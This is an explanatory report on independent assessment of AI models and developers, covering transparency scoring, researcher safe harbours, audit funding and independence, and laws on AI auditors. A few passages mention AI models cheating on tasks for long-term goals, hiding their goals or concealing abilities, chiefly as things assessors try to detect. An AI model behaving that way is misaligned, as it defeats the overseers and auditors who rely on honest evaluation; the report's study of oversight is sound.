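Academics assess companies as well as models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, scores developers on how much they disclose. Its 100 yes-or-no criteria cover subjects from training data to a model's effects on society. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies.

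| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about the data they used to build their models.

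The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. New companies with low scores don't fully explain the fall, since Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. But the researchers also rewrote the criteria and made several harder, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so stricter marking may explain part of the fall. AI21 Labs is a clearer example of decline, because it disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

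The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score doesn't mean its models are safer than Anthropic's. It is most useful to other assessors as a list of what they will have to ask companies for. For example, Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much of its test material also appeared in its training data.

### Public access and the safe harbour proposal

Most academics use the same interface as any customer, and the company can change the model behind it. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced a DeepSeek model with a newer version under the same name, so runs from before and after the switch tested different models. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its largest ordinary accounts, so bigger tests needed special approval.

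Safety researchers also risk having the company close their accounts or take legal action against them, because a researcher who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model may look exactly like someone who wants to use them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers make two voluntary promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith, public-interest researchers who follow established rules for reporting security flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for doing that research. Researchers need both because a company that promises not to sue can still end a study by cutting off access.

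The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of whether research was done in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. A company with this power could avoid keeping its promise to a researcher by deciding that an embarrassing study was not in good faith.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has since adopted part of the idea. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators the developer has selected, so it may not protect a researcher who never applied. The Transparency Index now also covers whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against researchers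 acting in good faith.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few chosen assessors much deeper access. This does little to help doctoral students who find flaws without being invited to look for them, though these students may be more willing than the chosen assessors to publish what they find.

### Money, time and careers

HAL cost $40,000, a large sum for an academic test, but ARC Prize's 12 launch-day runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $357,000. Academics with small budgets have to choose between testing more models and repeating each test. The HAL group chose more models, but skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one benchmark because running it would have cost about $20,000.

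OpenAI and Google gave HAL free credits to use their models, and OpenAI did the same for the Sol run in the Kirgis study. These credits cost the companies little and can make a study possible, but a group that relies on them has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. HAL's main funders are foundations and Princeton, which reduces that incentive.

The prospect of a job may create a stronger incentive than credits. Kevin Klyman, a lead researcher on the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised all the scores. A colleague reviewed his contributions. HAL's website lists co-authors at Amazon, Microsoft Research and xAI. None of this shows that anyone softened a result, and published data would make that easier to catch. It is much harder to notice when a student avoids a question because a future employer might dislike the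 answer.

Academics are often slow too. The 2025 index took a year to produce, and new models can make a study outdated before a journal accepts it. However, academics can spend longer on each result than assessors who work to a release date. SecureBio, for example, had only four business days to test Astra before its release, according to NPR.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

Every kind of assessor needs valid tests. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Kapoor writes in *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy* that evaluations "fail to measure what matters".

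Both study the faults of evaluations for a living, so they have some reason to stress those faults, but the evidence supports their claims. FrontierMath's answer key was wrong in many places, CORE-Bench's grader rejected correct work, and a high score on a virology test was little indication of whether beginners could grow a virus. All three are fairly simple tests of one model or one agent at a time.

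Deeper access doesn't solve this problem. An embedded assessor can see every test result and still be misled if the test measures the wrong thing. A governance reviewer can correctly find that a company followed its framework in releasing a model that scored below a danger threshold, even if the test was too easy or too narrow to detect the danger.

Security testers get more direct evidence when they try to break into a real system, because a successful break-in is the harm they are testing for. When they use a simulated network, they have the same difficulty as other evaluators in predicting what a model could do to a real one.

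Weak tests are still better than none. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Such conclusions are more reliable when they rest on several tests with different weaknesses, such as the virology test and the laboratory trial. Assessors should also give any evidence that a test predicts behaviour outside it. If they have none, they should limit their findings to the conditions they tested.

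## Laws that decide who may assess and who pays

A law can decide who may test an AI system, what they can see and who pays them, although it can't make a weak test good. Developers and assessors have mostly settled these questions in private contracts. Governments are starting to write rules, many of which describe qualified assessors in some detail but leave developers free to refuse them access.

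### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But auditors don't need a licence, and the employer or vendor chooses and pays them.

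Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that heavily influence employment decisions. Each employer judges whether its own tool does, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years.

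### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), assessors that have shown the state they understand AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first law, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status, for reasons that include conflicts of interest, false statements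 and poor cybersecurity.

SB 813 explicitly leaves companies free not to hire an IVO, and it gives IVOs no right of access to a developer's models, documents or employees. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on its methods, governance and funding. It doesn't have to report what it found at a particular company.

The bill's spring 2025 version gave civil immunity for harms caused by AI that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A later version, summarised by the California Assembly, would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and stricter voluntary ones. The final law contains neither the immunity nor the commission. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't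 decide the case. Developers therefore have less to gain from a lenient IVO than under the spring 2025 version, but they also have less reason to hire one at all.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. A test of what a model can do, such as METR's time horizon, appears to fall outside that definition.

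Registering is mostly paperwork. Auditors supply their contact details, any certifications they hold, the standards they use and a description of up to 500 words. They don't sit an exam, and the state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The rules on independence are more demanding. Auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one by itself
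- judge a system or control that they helped to design or run
- seek or accept a job with the company during the audit
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the subject of the audit

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this ban, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to be lenient during the audit.

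AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. The auditor gives the report to the company it audited, but AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it, so the public may never see this information. Transluce, by contrast, promised to publish similar information about its pilot at OpenAI.

In September, Newsom ordered the agency to implement both laws faster. The agency can publish its criteria and open the register early, but the ban on unregistered auditors will still begin in 2029 unless the legislature changes the date.

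### What the governor's experts proposed

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the same order gave a group of experts two months to suggest stronger laws and asked them to consider ideas such as requiring frontier developers to have an IVO on site. The state published the resulting report in November.

The central proposal of California's AI safety framework is that the state, rather than companies, should set baseline safety standards. Developers would then have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards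 into tests, have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

Those unredacted findings could be the most valuable part of this proposal. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, the company removed more than half of the most informative evidence before publication. Under the proposal, a regulator could read such evidence even if the public couldn't, and could judge whether the deletions protected trade secrets or the company's reputation. To do this, the state would need to employ people who understood the evidence.

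The state could also revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a suggestion that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Newsom will soon leave office, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, which the experts also recommended. CalMatters does not quote him making a similar promise about assessors.

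### Illinois, the EU and Washington

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large developers from 2028. The definition of a qualified auditor matters more when audits are compulsory than it does under SB 813, because a developer that dislikes every rigorous auditor can't go without an audit but can still look for a less rigorous auditor.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use outside evaluators for their riskiest models. Evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to respect commercial secrets. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is realistic while the field is so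 small, but it means a shortage of evaluators leads to fewer evaluations instead of later releases.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bring IVOs into federal law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. CNBC (2026) reports that Fathom, a policy non-profit that promotes IVOs, helped draft it. In September a senior House Democrat was still calling for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

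OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the IVO provision. It also endorsed both California laws on the day Newsom signed them, a month after Anthropic did. Neither law obliges the companies to admit an assessor they haven't chosen, so they gave up little by supporting the laws, though their support doesn't show that the laws are weak.

The White House accord, which President Trump presented to technology executives in late September, is weaker still. The one-page document encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding", but companies that ignore it face no fine. CNBC notes that nobody has settled how to fund these assessors, how much access they should get or whom they should report to.

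| Rule | Who is covered | What the assessor needs | Access | Who gets the findings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | No role in the tool and no stake in the employer or vendor | No general right of access | The public gets a summary | Up to $1,500 per violation for the employer |
| California, SB 813 | Assessors that want IVO status | Technical expertise and freedom from the company's control | None guaranteed | Not specified | Loss of IVO status |
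| California, AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | A team with the right skills, no impairing interests, no checking of its own work | None guaranteed, but the report must list gaps | The audited company | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |
| California experts' proposal | Major frontier developers and their assessors | A state licence | "Sufficient" | State regulators, without redactions | Loss of licence for the assessor |
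| EU code of practice | Developers that sign the safety chapter | Knowledge of the risk, testing experience, good security | "Appropriate", usually for at least 20 business days | The EU's AI Office gets available reports | None under the code, but fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Companies that sign | Independence | None guaranteed | Not specified | None |

The penalties in California's two laws fall on the assessor. An auditor that hides a conflict of interest can lose its registration. If a developer gives the auditor too little access, the only consequence it risks is a paragraph saying so in a report addressed to the developer.

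### When the company chooses and pays

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they are careful about what they say so that developers will invite them back. The pressure is greater when the developer also pays, because an assessor that writes a critical report can then lose income as well as access.

Older industries have had this problem for decades. Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. AB 1405 would stop auditors from judging their own work. It might also disqualify an auditor with a large consulting contract on another subject, depending on what counts as impairing the auditor's independence. The same question would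 arise for Accenture, which sells Claude to its clients and also evaluates it for Anthropic.

Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison, because they had government approval, as IVOs would. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the agencies were responding sensibly to their incentives. A strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for a lenient one came about a decade later and never threatened its survival.

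A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer than these cases to measuring how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there had to hire outside auditors to check their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated by other inspectors. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

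The trial changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment rather than the repeat inspections. Pollution is also easier to check than most claims about AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is likely to hide its goals.

### Other sources of money

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Large American companies pay about the same for financial audits. Even the smallest contribution could probably pay for a year of auditing at AAL-3, the second-highest of the AI Assurance Levels.

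The fund would also rotate assessors, so that none spent too long with one company. A weakness is that Koivula and Tlaie would start it through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. They want an independent non-profit to run it, but contributions would be voluntary, so companies could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Anthropic has said it favours pooled or government funding in the long term, and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to contribute jointly.

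California has considered two charges, but neither would pay assessors. AB 1405 lets the state charge auditors an annual fee to cover the cost of running the register. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a university group might not. The governor's experts suggested a surcharge on what developers pay their auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a public computing project. The surcharge would make audits slightly more expensive but would not make auditors more independent.

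Insurers could pay for assessments indirectly by charging lower premiums to companies that pass a credible one. An insurer that has to cover the damage has good reason to reject an assessment that understates the risk. But insurers can only offer discounts on risks they're willing to insure, and they may be unwilling to insure AI because one failure could harm many clients at once. Koivula and Tlaie add that the approach needs clear liability laws, because a developer that doesn't expect to pay for an accident has little reason to insure against it.

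Philanthropy currently funds some of the best-known assessors. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It could therefore decline payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Few assessors can raise that much, and donors can lose interest. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to fund the whole field.

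METR's experience also shows the limits of financial independence. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. None of these funding schemes would remove that pressure by itself, because developers would still control access. A legal right of access would reduce it, since a developer couldn't shut an assessor out over a critical report.

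### Fathom's licensed verifiers and Scholl's objection

Fathom has promoted IVOs since June 2025, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names it as the source of SB 813. Under Fathom's plan, the government would set outcome-based safety standards, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private bodies to check whether developers met them. Developers that volunteered and passed would get some protection from lawsuits. An IVO that let unsafe systems through could lose its licence.

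Fathom hopes IVOs will compete to invent better tests, which a government department might be slow to do. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts that assessors who depend on developers for income may "start rubber-stamping stuff". He told CNBC that this is why the government has to oversee them. Fathom itself takes no corporate donations.

Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI for his doctorate at RAND, thinks independent verification organizations (IVOs) would compete on speed and price, because developers want their certificates quickly and cheaply. An IVO that spends an extra month looking for hidden problems costs more, delays the release and is more likely to bring bad news. In his view, the profitable strategy is therefore to do the minimum that the government requires.

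Customers often correct this in other markets. Someone who buys a building wants it to have passed a strict fire inspection because they could be hurt in a fire. Scholl doubts that AI customers would be as careful, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Some buyers might even prefer a developer that spent less on safety checks and more on features.

Scholl also contrasts Fathom's version with an older proposal by Jack Clark of Anthropic and Gillian Hadfield, one of Newsom's four experts. Under that proposal, private regulators could penalize developers. In Fathom's version, he says, an IVO can only refuse a certificate, and it loses a customer when it does.

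SB 813 avoids part of this problem by accident, because it offers no immunity and so a certificate from a lenient IVO isn't worth much. Such a certificate would be worth more if a later law restored the immunity or made certificates compulsory. The experts' proposal would make assessment compulsory, so their other suggestion, that the state assign the assessors, would become much more important.

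Scholl also objects to assignment, at least as a fix for Fathom's plan, because IVOs that get their clients at random no longer have to compete for them, and the plan would lose the innovation it promises. But the state could give more assignments to IVOs whose findings held up when someone repeated the tests. IVOs would then compete to satisfy the state instead of the developer, and a new test that caught something others had missed would win them business.

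### An auditor of auditors

Giving more work to better IVOs requires someone to check their work. This "auditor of auditors" would also address Scholl's point about timing, because it could catch a lenient assessor before a disaster exposed the leniency.

Suppose an IVO earns an extra $2 million a year by going easy on one client, and that losing its licence would cost it $20 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence in a given year is above 10%. If only a disaster would expose the IVO, and disasters happen once in several decades, the chance is far below 10%. But if a reviewer repeats a third of all audits and recognises half of the lenient ones it repeats, the chance of being caught is about 17%, and leniency is no longer profitable.

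This works only if the government actually takes the licence away. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few would be left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000. If the IVO in the example faced only a fine of that size, leniency would still be profitable even if the reviewer caught it every time. With so few qualified AI assessors, a regulator would find it hard to close one down, and would need penalties between a small fine and the loss of a licence, such as larger fines or a ban on new clients.

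The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in response to Enron to oversee auditors. Listed companies and brokers fund most of its work through a levy. In 2023 its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they examined, the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. The finding still suggests that inspections uncover many deficient audits, and that two decades of inspections haven't fixed the problem.

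California's AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to repeat audits at random. It lets the agency investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, and it requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so the agency could examine it. But a system that relies on complaints may receive very few, as New York City's did. An auditor's own employees are the most likely to complain, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to retaliate against those who do.

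A body that audits frontier AI assessors would need the same access as the assessors, which developers would resist because it doubles the number of outsiders who hold their secrets. It would also need staff as skilled as theirs. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and a regulator doing this work would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

It couldn't make up for gaps in the science either. A reviewer can find that an IVO skipped a test, misreported a score or ignored a document, but repeating a poor test only repeats its error. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest where the field has no agreed methods, as with the risk of losing control of AI. It is weakest for questions that anyone with access can check again, such as whether a filter was running.

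### Licences for people

Most of these rules apply to organisations, but a good firm can send a weak team. AB 1405 addresses this by requiring the people on an audit to have the necessary skills as a group, though it lets the auditor decide whether they do.

The law treats licensed accountants differently, letting them meet its requirements on independence and competence by following their own profession's rules. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Those rules require accountants to be competent in the work they take on, and the board has long experience of disciplining them. But an accounting licence is not evidence that an accountant can tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one.

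No single licence could cover the work. Guidelines for policymakers by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues call for experts in fields including privacy, mental health and cybersecurity, and for attention to the incentives inside AI companies. A general certificate that all these people could pass would have to be shallow. Licensing people for particular tasks, as accreditation already does for firms, would make more sense. A virologist could then sign off on a biology test without having to understand network security.

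Licensing individual auditors would have a clear advantage over licensing firms, because an auditor who signed a misleading report couldn't leave that record behind by moving to another firm. A manager who wanted a softer conclusion would also have less power over an auditor who could lose the right to practise. The UK government has a different reason for starting with individuals. It thinks the market is too young to accredit firms.

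Professional rules can also cover matters that the Californian laws leave to contracts. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. If licences required assessors to keep editorial control, no licensed assessor could accept a developer's demand for a veto over the report. At present, an assessor that refuses such a demand has to worry that a competitor will accept it.

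Examiners would still have to decide what a competent assessor should be able to do. A written exam would mostly test knowledge of the standards, many of which don't exist yet. In a practical exam, examiners could plant faults in a system, such as a filter that fails on one route or a model trained to conceal an ability, and count how many each candidate finds. The results would also help estimate how often qualified assessors miss problems, which people who rely on audits currently have no estimate of.
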